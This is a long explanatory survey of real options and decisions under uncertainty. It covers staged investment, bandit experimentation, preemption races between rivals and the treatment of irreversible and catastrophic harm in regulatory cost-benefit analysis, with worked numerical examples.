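Graham-Tomasi credits Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984) with the idea that learning can depend on development. He adds that people often learn more by conserving, which strengthens the case for preservation.

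### A first stage that loses money

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) distinguishes two reasons a firm may not know what a project will cost. *Technical uncertainty* concerns how much time, effort and material the work will take, which the firm discovers only by doing it. *Input cost uncertainty* concerns wages, material prices and government regulations, which change regardless of whether the firm is building.

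In his example of technical uncertainty, the first stage of a project costs 1. There is an even chance that this completes the work; otherwise, the firm needs a second stage costing 4. The finished project is worth 2.8. The expected cost is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, so the net present value is −0.2 and the firm would reject the project under the usual rule. But the firm can stop if it finds that it needs the second stage, and it would, because that stage costs more than the finished project is worth. Starting is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 2.8 = 0.4.

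His example for input costs is a project worth 3.2 that costs 3 today and will cost either 2 or 4 next period, with equal probability. Investing now gains 0.2. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls to 2, so its expected gain is ½ × 1.2 = 0.6, and it should wait.

Technical uncertainty alone never gives a firm a reason to wait, because nothing becomes clearer until the work begins. Many projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck applied his model to nuclear power plants in the 1980s, whose builders faced engineering difficulties as well as changing regulations. Suppose that in his first example the first stage's cost will also change next period, from 1 to either 0.5 or 1.5. If it falls, starting will be worth 0.9, and if it rises, the firm will drop the project. Waiting is then worth 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 from starting at once.

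Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived a rule for projects with many stages. The firm receives the benefit only if it completes them all, but it can stop at any point. Let C be the expected remaining cost, μ the expected final benefit before subtracting that cost, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how far the result is likely to fall from the average. They assume that the benefit follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The firm should continue as long as

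C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all values of Y that are at least μ, so it rises with both μ and σ. The table applies the rule to a project with an expected remaining cost of 100.

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which the firm should continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
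| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the firm should continue even if it expects the finished product to have negative value. The results of the next stage may be much better than expected, and if they aren't, the firm can stop without completing the product. Similarly, a company may be right to buy a seismic survey for an oil field on which it expects to lose money, even though the survey adds nothing to the field's value.

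Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied this rule to American subsidies for making liquid fuel from coal, using mid-1980 data. Politicians had been debating a crash programme to build a large industry. The economists thought the government should ask only whether the fuel was promising enough to investigate further. Estimates of its cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, a $10 billion subsidy programme would reduce the standard deviation of that cost by $10 a barrel, and the industry would produce a million barrels a day. They found that the programme was worth starting even if the government expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. If the government had to commit to the whole programme at the outset, it would be worthwhile only if the fuel were about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil.

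The $11 figure is based on the assumption that every dollar of subsidy removes the same amount of uncertainty. If most of the uncertainty is resolved only in the later stages, the government should require better prospects before it starts.

### How long to keep trying

A gambler has one slot machine that pays a steady income and another that may be better or may pay nothing. She can judge the second only by playing it. Economists call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine's nickname, the one-armed bandit. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version with a simple solution. One of its examples is a new drug that is either better than the established one or completely ineffective, so a single cure shows that it works.

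The safe machine pays s a year. The risky machine, if it is good, pays prizes at random times, on average λ times a year, for an average yearly income of g, which is higher than s. If it is bad, it never pays anything. The gambler believes with probability p that it is good. If she is short-sighted, she compares this year's expected incomes, gp and s, and plays the risky machine only when p is above s/g. With a safe income of 1 and a risky income of 2, she stops playing it when p falls to 0.5.

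A gambler who looks ahead also counts what she may learn. Each year without a prize makes her more pessimistic. In a short interval dt without one, her belief changes by

dp = −λp(1 − p) dt.

The first prize settles the question, and p jumps to 1. Near the point of giving up, playing on costs her s − gp a year in lost income. In return, she has a chance of λp a year of winning a prize, after which she can collect g instead of s for ever. At an interest rate of r, that improvement is worth (g − s)/r. If no prize comes, she is about to stop anyway and loses nothing more. She should therefore stop when

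s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

If the interest rate is a quarter of the news rate λ, for example 4 per cent a year and 0.16 prizes a year, the condition becomes 1 − 2p = 4p, and she stops when her belief falls to one sixth. Starting from a belief of 0.5, she reaches that point after about ten years without a prize. A good machine has a one-in-five chance of paying nothing for that long, so she will sometimes abandon a good one. At the start, her plan is worth as much as a certain income of about 1.27 a year, although a short-sighted gambler with the same belief would see no advantage in the risky machine.

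A less patient gambler gives up earlier. If the interest rate equals the news rate, she stops when her probability that the machine is good falls to one third. If good machines pay so rarely that the interest rate is four times the news rate, she stops at 0.44, close to the short-sighted rule.

### Waiting for someone else to try

Keller and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when several people face the same choice and can see one another's results. For example, health authorities in different countries may test the same drug, or oil companies may explore the same region. In the model, the risky machines are either good for everyone or bad for everyone.

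Two gamblers who cooperate should keep playing at lower beliefs than one would alone, because a prize helps both. With the same numbers, they should stop when their belief falls to 0.1. But if each considers only her own income, they stop at 0.17, as one gambler would on her own. At a belief of 0.12, an extra year of play costs the player 0.76 in lost income, and the chance of a prize is worth 0.48 to each gambler. Together they gain by continuing, but neither wants to play because the player's loss exceeds her own gain.

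They also experiment less before they stop entirely. If the two gamblers behave alike, both play the risky machine full-time only until their belief falls to about 0.41. Below that, each spends more and more time on the safe machine and relies on the other's results. Keller and colleagues show that two gamblers can learn faster if they take turns and share the burden more equally. With ever shorter turns, they can do nearly as much experimenting as a cooperating pair, but they still do it too slowly.

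This free-riding is robust, but its severity depends on how conclusive a success is. In this model one prize proves that the machine is good, so a pioneer has nothing to gain from later trials by others. If a success is only encouraging, it may bring others back to experimenting, and the pioneer can learn from them. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) calls this an encouragement effect, which can lead a player to persist longer than she would alone. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) give one of two players a better technology for exploring. Every equilibrium of the kind they study involves the same amount of experimentation, but the players may get their answer faster in some equilibria than in others.

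The valley example shows how visible trials can leave everyone waiting. Suppose two authorities own similar valleys, and a trial on a tenth of the land costs 1. An authority that runs the trial gets 3.6. If it waits while its neighbour runs one, it learns the result without paying and gets 5, but if both wait, each gets only 1. Each would therefore like the other to go first. If they can't coordinate and behave alike, each runs the trial with a probability of 65 per cent, at which waiting and trying have the same average payoff. The chance that neither runs it is then about one in eight. On average, each authority gets 3.6, no more than it would get with no neighbour to learn from.

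The company that builds the first large plant pays to learn what such plants cost, while its competitors learn it without building one. The company may therefore decide against a plant that would be worth building for the industry as a whole. Weitzman and colleagues considered this the only truly convincing argument for subsidising fuel made from coal.

### When the lesson comes too late

A trial is useful only if it does limited harm. In the valley, developing a tenth of the land caused a tenth of the loss. If the first access road spoiled the whole river, the authority would lose 8 in the bad case even if it stopped there, and the trial would be worth only 0.2 + 5 − 4 = 1.2.

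In the bandit problem, bad news means that nothing happens, and the gambler loses only some income while she finds out. With some technologies, the bad news is the disaster itself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes a disaster at a rate of 5 per cent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen only to 6.3 per cent. To learn this, its users accepted a 3.9 per cent chance of a disaster within those ten years. That risk might be worth taking if they could undo the damage, but if the damage is irreversible, the clearest evidence of danger comes too late to be useful.

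Unknown thresholds pose a different problem. Suppose a lake will change permanently if its pollution passes some level between 0 and 10 units, with every level equally likely. It now holds 4 units and is still healthy, so the threshold lies between 4 and 10. If the town keeps pollution at 4, it can watch the lake for decades without learning anything more about the threshold. If it lets pollution rise to 5, the lake has a one-in-six chance of changing. If the lake survives, the town knows the threshold is above 5, but the next unit carries a one-in-five risk.

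The town can find the threshold only by crossing it. Each safe step makes the remaining range smaller and the next step more dangerous. If the town rightly stops at 5 because the next unit isn't worth the risk, nothing it sees at 5 will give it a reason to continue. Waiting for information makes sense only if the information can come from elsewhere, such as studies of similar lakes. Graham-Tomasi notes that his version of the quasi-option model can't represent such thresholds because it leaves out uncertainty about how the resource responds to use.

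A healthy-looking lake is less reassuring when the effects of pollution are delayed. Suppose pollution rises by one unit every five years and the change appears ten years after the lake crosses the threshold. When pollution reaches 6, clear water means only that the threshold is above 4, and there is a one-in-three chance that the lake has already passed it. A ten-year pause would let the town see the results of its earlier steps. If the lake has already passed the threshold, pausing won't save it, though reducing pollution before the change appears might. A town that pauses for ten years after every step will learn whether each one was safe before taking the next, but its discharges will rise more slowly.

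### Pilots

When full commitment is too risky but she would learn too little by waiting, a decision-maker may be able to run a pilot, a small trial she can abandon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for a company considering an AI system while the available models keep improving.

The company has three choices. It can deploy the system now, pay a sunk cost and start earning, but the installed system will benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. It can wait, see how good AI becomes and then decide whether to deploy. Or it can run a pilot, which earns nothing now but teaches staff how to prepare data, redesign work and check results. The company then decides later whether to deploy, as it would after waiting, but with more skilled staff.

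In Tewari's main example, the sunk cost of deployment is 2, and the later surplus is the company's skill multiplied by the quality of AI, which is 1 today. Without a pilot, the company's skill is 0.8, so later deployment is profitable only if AI quality exceeds 2.5. The pilot costs 0.12 and raises skill to 1.2, which lowers the required quality to about 1.67.

| Expected later quality of AI | Share of improvement an early system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
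|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. With an expected quality of 1.8, the learning is worth about 0.22, nearly twice what the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI, with the same average, makes waiting and piloting more attractive but does not change the value of deploying now.

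Faster progress can also be a reason to postpone full deployment. When an early system gets only 20 per cent of the benefit of later improvements, raising expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now and 0.61 to the value of the pilot. If the company can easily replace the AI model inside its system, it gets most of the benefit and has less reason to postpone full deployment.

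Tewari shows that piloting early and committing late can be best, but not how often it is. He chose the numbers for illustration, and his proof relies on making the learning from pilots large enough. He also assumes that the company knows in advance exactly how much skill it will gain, so the pilot builds skill without reducing uncertainty. News about AI quality still arrives with time. In Pindyck's project, by contrast, the first stage is valuable because the firm doesn't know what it will find.

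Tewari's model has only two periods, and he assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and that a system that is easy to upgrade costs no more than one that isn't. He represents competition only as a fixed cost of delay, which favours deploying now. He works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject.

The model also caps the company's loss at the price of the pilot. That is reasonable for a trial inside one office, but less so when a whole society adopts AI and harm may spread well beyond the people running the trial.

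Even a harmless pilot preserves the option to stop only if the company is prepared to stop. Tewari advises companies to decide which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the project. In Pindyck's first example, starting is worth 0.4 to a firm that will stop if the project turns out to need the expensive second stage. If the firm's managers would finish the project regardless, starting is worth −0.2, and they should not start.

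## Preemption: how rivals destroy the value of waiting

An authority that waits for news, or a company that runs a pilot before committing, assumes the opportunity will still be there when it is ready, but often a competitor can take it first. As Huisman, Kort and colleagues point out in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (2004), a firm's option to open a shop in a good location lasts only until another firm opens one there. *Preemption* means moving earlier than one would like, to stop a rival from moving first.

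*Preemption games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) gives an example from mining. Bolivia opened El Mutún, a huge and remote iron ore deposit, to private investors in the 1980s. The deposit was so expensive to develop that nobody took it for two decades. In late 2005, with commodity prices rising, the Brazilian company EBX seized it ahead of rivals based in China and India.

### Why neither firm can wait

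Suppose a new machine gets cheaper every year, and a firm without competitors would buy it in year ten. Now suppose two identical firms, A and B, want the machine, and the first to buy it will earn more than the second. If A plans to buy in year ten, B does better by buying in year nine. A can foresee this and plan for year eight, and so on.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes the first purchase happen earlier, at the date when leading is worth no more than following. One firm buys then and the other buys later, and both do equally well because the leader gives up its whole advantage by buying too early. This equality need not hold with more than two firms.

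The firms in their model faced no uncertainty. Frank Smets added uncertainty in 1991, in a model of two companies competing internationally, and Dixit and Pindyck put a simpler version in their book. Steven Grenadier applied the idea to property development, and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort worked out what happens when both firms want to lead at the same moment.

### A worked case

Two identical firms can each enter a new market at a sunk cost of 1. Let x be the value of a permanent monopoly in that market. It fluctuates like the project value in the trigger model, with interest and payout rates both 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, so b is 2. A firm without rivals should enter when x reaches 2, and until then its option to enter is worth x²/4. Once both firms are in, each earns half the monopoly profit. The firm that enters second loses only profit, whereas *Strategic Preemption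 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses races in which the loser also bears any disaster.

It is easiest to start with the follower. After the leader has entered, nobody can preempt the follower, so it can wait as long as it likes. Its half of the market is worth x/2, and by the trigger formula it should enter when that reaches 2, which means x = 4. It then gains 2 − 1 = 1. A dollar paid when x reaches 4 is worth (x/4)² today, so the follower's value is

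F = x²/16.

The leader pays 1 and gets the whole market, but loses half of it when x reaches 4. That half will then be worth 2, so the loss counts as 2 × (x/4)² = x²/8 today. The leader's value is

L = x − 1 − x²/8.

Setting L equal to F gives 3x² − 16x + 16 = 0, so x is either 4/3 or 4. Each firm would rather follow when x is below 4/3 and lead when x is between 4/3 and 4. At x = 2, for example, leading is worth 0.5 and following 0.25, so a firm that expects its rival to enter at 2 should enter just before. The same reasoning applies to any planned entry point between 4/3 and 4, so one firm enters at 4/3 and the other at 4.

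Before anyone enters, each firm's option is worth x²/16, a quarter of what it would be worth to a firm without rivals. Together, the two options are worth half as much as one exclusive option. Half of the difference pays for a second plant, and the other half is lost because the first firm enters when x reaches 4/3 instead of 2.

The loss in the value of waiting depends on how much the second firm can still earn. If each firm gets a share s of the monopoly profit once both have entered, the same steps give a leader's trigger of 2/(2 − s).

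| Each firm's profit once both are in, as a share of monopoly profit | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at | Value of each firm's option when x is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no rivalry) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.67 | 0.141 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 4.00 | 0.063 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 8.00 | 0.016 |
| Nothing | 1.00 | Never | 0 |

In the last row, the winner takes all, so each firm wants to enter as soon as x exceeds the cost of 1. This eliminates the value of waiting, and the usual net present value rule gives the right timing.

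Volatility also matters less when a firm has rivals. If volatility rises from 20 to 40 per cent, a firm without rivals should raise its trigger from 2 to 3.73. With two firms that split the monopoly profit equally, the leader's trigger rises from 1.33 to 2.28. If the winner takes all, the leader's trigger stays at 1 at any volatility.

### When both firms jump at once

In the worked case, the two firms never enter at the same time, because x rises to 4/3 from below, and at that point leading and following are worth the same. If a government instead opens the market when x is already 2, leading is worth 0.5 and following 0.25, but if both firms enter at once, each gets 2/2 − 1 = 0. Each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out, and because the firms are identical, the payoffs don't determine which one should enter.

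Huisman and colleagues let each firm enter with some probability, and if neither does, they immediately try again. Each firm is indifferent between entering and not entering when that probability is (L − F)/(L − M), where L, F and M are the values of leading, following and entering together. Here the probability is one half, so each firm has a one-in-three chance of leading, and there is a one-in-three chance that both enter. On average each gets 0.25, the same as a follower. If the market opens when x is 1.5, both enter only one time in eleven, but each then loses 0.25.

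Smets, and Dixit and Pindyck, ruled out collisions by assuming that the leader is chosen at random, as if by a coin toss. At x = 2, this assumption would raise each firm's value to 0.375. Huisman and colleagues consider it reasonable in some settings, such as a trade fair where one firm happens to hold its press conference before the other.

### Rivals who still wait

A firm with a clear cost advantage can keep much of the value of its option to wait. If one of the two firms must pay 1.2 to enter instead of 1, it would not want to enter first until x reached 1.73, so the lower-cost firm can safely wait until just before then. If the higher cost is more than about 1.31, the lower-cost firm can wait until x reaches 2, as it would with no rival. Huisman and colleagues report that a high-cost firm may even gain from an increase in its own cost. If it already earns profits in the market, it keeps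 them for longer when its rival has less reason to hurry.

Firms that already share a market may both hold back from investing. Suppose each earns profits worth x, and a new machine costs 1. A firm with the only machine earns 1.4x while its rival drops to 0.8x, and once both have one, each earns 1.2x. If they race, one buys when x reaches 2.5 and the other when x reaches 5. The prospect of that race makes each firm worth 0.96 when x is 1, compared with 1 if the machine had never been invented.

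If both firms instead wait until x is 10, each is worth 1.01. Neither gains by buying earlier. Even when x is 4, the best time to buy first, doing so would leave a firm 0.2 worse off. But if the only owner of a machine earned more than 1.6x, a firm would gain by buying first. This agrees with Fudenberg and Tirole's result that firms can sustain late, joint adoption if the gain from preemption is small enough.

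Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that research rivals may hold back even though only one of them can win the patent. In her model, a laboratory pays a sunk cost to start a project and then has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, so starting first doesn't guarantee the patent. Once one laboratory starts, the other could lose its option at any time, which gives it a reason to start sooner. Because the first to start sets off a race, both may prefer to wait until the patent is worth more. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

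The table applies her formulas to a patent whose value does not grow on average and has a volatility of 40 per cent. The interest rate is 4 per cent, and each active project has a 4 per cent chance of success a year. Patent values are given as multiples of the cost of one project.

| Arrangement | Patent value when the first project starts | Patent value when the second starts |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory without a rival | 7.5 | None |
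| Two rivals who race | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Two rivals who hold back | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Two laboratories with one owner | 8.3 | 15.7 |

If two rival laboratories both hold back, they start at the same time, and later than a laboratory with no competition would. A single owner of both projects would start one earlier and keep the other in reserve. At a volatility of 20 per cent, however, the rivals do not both hold back, because one would gain by starting first. The first project then starts at 2.5 and the second at 4.9, compared with 4.0 for a laboratory without a rival. Weeds found that rivals are more likely to hold back when volatility or the interest rate is higher, and when discoveries are less frequent.

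Wherever the firms might hold back, they might also race. Weeds expects them to hold back because both do better that way, but a laboratory that doubts its rival will wait has reason to start first. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, however, joint investment is the only equilibrium if demand is volatile enough, or if its average growth is close to the interest rate. The two firms then invest at the best date for society.

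Secrecy can make rivals wait longer or act sooner. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model rivals whose private information changes over time, as when competing laboratories improve their innovations. Suppose a laboratory can patent an invention for 10 today, or spend a year improving it and patent it for 14. If it knows that its rival is about to file, it must file now. If it doesn't know whether the rival is about to file, it should wait as long as it puts the chance of being beaten below two in seven. Two laboratories that are ready to file may therefore keep working, each unaware that the other is ready, but a laboratory may also file too early for fear of a rival that has nothing to patent.

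Preemption disappears if it is better to be second. Suppose the follower in the worked case can copy the leader's plant at a cost of k. The follower's value rises to x²/(16k), and because the follower now enters at x = 4k, the leader's value falls to x − 1 − x²/(8k). If k is below three-quarters, leading is worth less than following at every x. Each firm then waits for the other to go first in what economists call a *war of attrition*, like the two valley authorities that both hoped to learn from a neighbour's trial.

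The follower's advantage can also come from better technology or from information. Huisman and colleagues describe a leader that commits to an old technology while the follower waits for a new one. In Thijssen, Huisman and Kort's *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (2003), the first firm to invest wins a larger market share, but the second learns from the first firm's investment whether the project is good. The firms rush to invest if the leader's advantage is greater, and wait for each other if the follower's is.

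### Evidence from a laboratory and from Vancouver

The 2008 working-paper version of the El Mutún article reports an experiment by Anderson and colleagues that tested the winner-takes-all case on 72 students. Each student watched the value of an investment rise and fall on a screen and could seize it by pressing a key. The payoff was the value at that moment minus a private cost, drawn at random between 50 and 80. The opportunity could vanish at any time, so the students had a reason not to wait too long. They first played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, then ten more alone.

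Because the students didn't know each other's costs, some waiting can be optimal in theory even in a group. A student with a cost of 65 should invest at a value no higher than about 70. The same student investing alone should wait until the value reaches 97.5 or 117, depending on which of two settings determined how the value moved.

| | Students alone | Students in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
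| Median value at investment, setting that favours less waiting | About 80 | 66 to 67 |
| Median value at investment, setting that favours more waiting | About 87 | 66 to 67 |

Competition thus brought investment forward and removed the difference between the two settings, as the theory predicts. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, and the one with the highest less than 5 per cent. Other predictions were less accurate. Students playing alone mostly invested too early. Those in groups seemed to add much the same margin to any cost, although in theory the margin should shrink as the cost rises. Their margins also fell over the 25 rounds, so they may have needed time to learn how soon they had to invest.

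In *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) looked for the same effect among property developers, using data on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They split the volatility of returns into a part shared with the wider market and a part specific to local property. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local part reduced the chance of development by 13 per cent, about as much as a 9 per cent fall in real prices.

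Small developers might also hold back because they dislike risk and can't insure against a fall in local prices, but that alone doesn't explain why they would hold back less when they face more competition. Bulan and colleagues found that volatility mattered less where a project had more potential competitors nearby, and that it had almost no effect on the 5 per cent of units facing the most. The number of competitors had little effect of its own. Preemption would produce this pattern, although competitors weren't randomly assigned to sites, so crowded neighbourhoods may have differed in other ways.

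Economists disagreed about whether competition erodes the value of waiting. Some argued that waiting keeps its value even in competitive markets, for instance because no two building sites are perfect substitutes.

### What gives the option back

A firm can wait safely if it holds an exclusive right to the opportunity. Weeds gives oil leases and patents as examples. If a government sold the only licence for the market in the worked case, the winner would wait until x reached 2. Firms would bid up to x²/4 for the licence, so the government would collect value that a race would have destroyed.

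The stage at which the right is granted matters. A patent on a finished invention lets its owner choose when to build a factory, but the prospect of that patent can set off a race among the laboratories trying to make the invention. In Weeds's model, the danger of preemption comes from the winner-takes-all patent.

Rivals can also agree on who invests first. With a binding agreement in the worked case, the leader would enter at x = 2 and the follower at x = 4. The leader's position would be worth x²/8 and the follower's x²/16, which is 50% more in total than in a race. Neither firm would choose the smaller amount, so the leader would have to pay the other to accept it. Huisman and colleagues doubt that such a bargain would hold. The payment would be illegal, and nothing would force the leader to make it after investing. A follower that expected this would go back to racing. Paying in advance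 would help only if something stopped the follower from taking the money and investing anyway.

A joint venture avoids the problem because the partners share one profit. In the worked case they would build a single plant at x = 2, and each partner's half would be worth x²/8, twice as much as in a race. Competition authorities usually ask the partners in a research venture to show that it will fund projects nobody would otherwise undertake now. Weeds sees a difficulty with this, because a venture that replaces a preemptive race is valuable because it would start later.

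Customers may still prefer a patent race to a joint venture, which can weaken the partners' incentive to be efficient or lead them to fix prices. Weeds's case for cooperation also assumes that the public's benefit from the invention stays proportional to the patent's value. If early discovery brings the public large additional benefits, a wasteful race may serve the public better than a well-timed venture.

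## Irreversible and catastrophic harm in regulatory cost-benefit analysis

A laboratory or an oil company deciding when to act counts mainly its own profit. A regulator also has to count harm to everyone else, some of which may be permanent or enormous. Lawmakers often single out such harms for extra care, but they tend to conflate three reasons for it: the harm may be impossible to undo, it may be very large, or money may not make up for it.

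A harm may be permanent, very large or impossible to compensate for, but it need not be all three. A landowner who fills in an ordinary pond does permanent harm, but it is small, and the neighbours might accept a few thousand dollars for it. A deep recession costs a country a vast sum, but the economy usually recovers. The death of a child is permanent, and no payment makes up for it.

If a harm is irreversible, the regulator has to consider when to act, because she may learn more before the harm is done. If a harm is very large, multiplying its size by its probability may understate how much people should pay to avoid it. Suppose a society has resources of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 90 of them. The expected loss is 0.9. If the society's well-being is the logarithm of its resources, it should pay up to 2.3 to remove the risk, and if its relative risk aversion is 2, it should pay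 up to 8.3. The excess over 0.9 reflects risk aversion and not option value, because the example involves no learning or later decision. If money can't make up for a harm, the harm is hard to price, since economists usually measure a loss by what people would pay to avoid it or accept as compensation.

### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed separate rules for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how likely or serious an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes.

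The first principle states the theory of option value as a legal rule, and an option can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a dam will destroy the only population of a river fish. Biologists can keep a breeding stock in tanks at a cost of 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that later research will show the fish to be worth 30, in which case they can restore it for 5. The breeding stock is then worth 0.1 × (30 − 5) = 2.5, so the government should pay for it at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 3.

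Many people would object to that last step because they value the fish for its own sake. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, separates this objection from the argument about options. He points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards. People who call a loss irreversible may mean that staying flexible is valuable while the future is uncertain, or they may mean that the thing lost is unique. Those who mean the second would object to the loss itself, even if nobody expected to learn more about the fish.

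In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for a special rule for catastrophic risks. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution fall now and its benefits come in the distant future. A regulator may also be unable to assign any probabilities to the outcomes. The first two grounds concern human failings, so they support careful analysis and a commitment to act on it, but they don't show that an analyst who has already counted the catastrophe properly should add a further margin. The third gives stronger support for a separate rule, because a regulator can't calculate an expected value without probabilities.

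Precaution can do irreversible harm too. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but objected to strong forms that forbid any step carrying a risk, because regulation carries risks as well. A health authority that holds back a new drug for fear of permanent side effects may lose patients the drug would have saved. Climate policy has the same difficulty, because money spent on equipment to cut emissions can't be recovered, while the emissions themselves have lasting effects. A regulator who takes precautions to keep an option open, as Sunstein proposes, therefore has to count any permanent losses that the precautions cause.

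### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 article, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future, whatever happens to the climate. Under his assumptions, the amount has no upper limit, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

As catastrophes get worse, they become less likely, but an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable to the people who live through them. The theorem depends on which of these changes is faster. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The amount each catastrophe adds to the value of a guaranteed unit of consumption is the catastrophe's probability multiplied by the unit's value in that case.

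The table does this for two sets of probabilities. Both give a 1 in 100 chance that consumption halves once. With the thin tail, a second halving is 10 times less likely than the first, a third is 100 times less likely than the second, and so on. With the fat tail, the chance of k halvings is 1 in 100 × k⁴, which falls much more slowly as k grows.

| Number of halvings | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Added with the thin tail | Chance with the fat tail | Added with the fat tail |
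|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.016 | 1 in 1,600 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1,024 | Almost 0 | 1 in 62,500 | 0.016 |
| 10 | About 1 million | Almost 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1.05 |
| 20 | About 1 trillion | Almost 0 | 1 in 16 million | 68,700 |

The additions soon become negligible with the thin tail and total about 0.06, but with the fat tail they eventually grow without limit, so the total is infinite.

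Weitzman expected fat tails because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and the true spread may be much wider than the data suggest. If they knew that the outcomes followed a bell curve with a given spread, extreme outcomes would be negligible. But averaging over the possible spreads produces a distribution with a fat tail for any finite number of observations. To keep his answer from being infinite, Weitzman limited how bad the worst case could be. He then showed that the amount people should give up rises without bound as that limit is relaxed.

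William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only if society is strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and people cannot learn and act in time. The last condition connects the theorem to the economics of waiting, because Weitzman's model has no second decision. A society that can monitor the climate and change its policies may avoid the most extreme outcomes in the tail.

In a 2011 article, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck objected that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit to grow without limit. After twenty halvings, people would be living on a millionth of what they consume today, so the largest number in the table describes a world in which everyone would have starved. Capping the value makes the total finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. With the table's figures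 and a cap of 16, the catastrophes add 0.056 with the thin tail and 0.053 with the fat one.

But if the cap is about a million, they add 0.057 with the thin tail and 4.8 with the fat one. Pindyck's objection removes the infinity, but with a fat tail the answer still depends heavily on the cap, which an analyst cannot determine from climate data. She can at least publish results for several caps, so that readers see how much her conclusion depends on that choice.

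### What American agencies have to do

Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of new rules. Under the September 2003 version, which discusses real options, an agency that lacks data may treat postponing its decision as one of the alternatives. If time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, the agency can assign a benefit to the option to delay and count it as a cost of acting at once. It must also analyse the costs of delay, including any harm to health, safety or the environment.

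The passage's example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, which suggests equipment that a company must buy to comply with a rule. On that reading, the passage favours regulating later. The same reasoning favours regulating sooner when the pollution is permanent and the equipment is easy to resell, but an agency that looks only for sunk investments will miss this.

OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the new version lowered the discount rate to 2 per cent, gave guidance on who gains and who loses from a rule, and explained when agencies may count effects outside the United States. The 2003 version set rates of 3 and 7 per cent. For permanent harm, the lower rate can matter more than any option value. A loss of $1 a year for ever has a present value of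 about $14 at 7 per cent, $33 at 3 per cent and $50 at 2 per cent.

The revised Circular A-4 was to apply to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, including the passage on real options. Economists continued to debate the revision. Joseph Cordes's *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) draws on his comments as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft and supports updating the circular, with some caveats.

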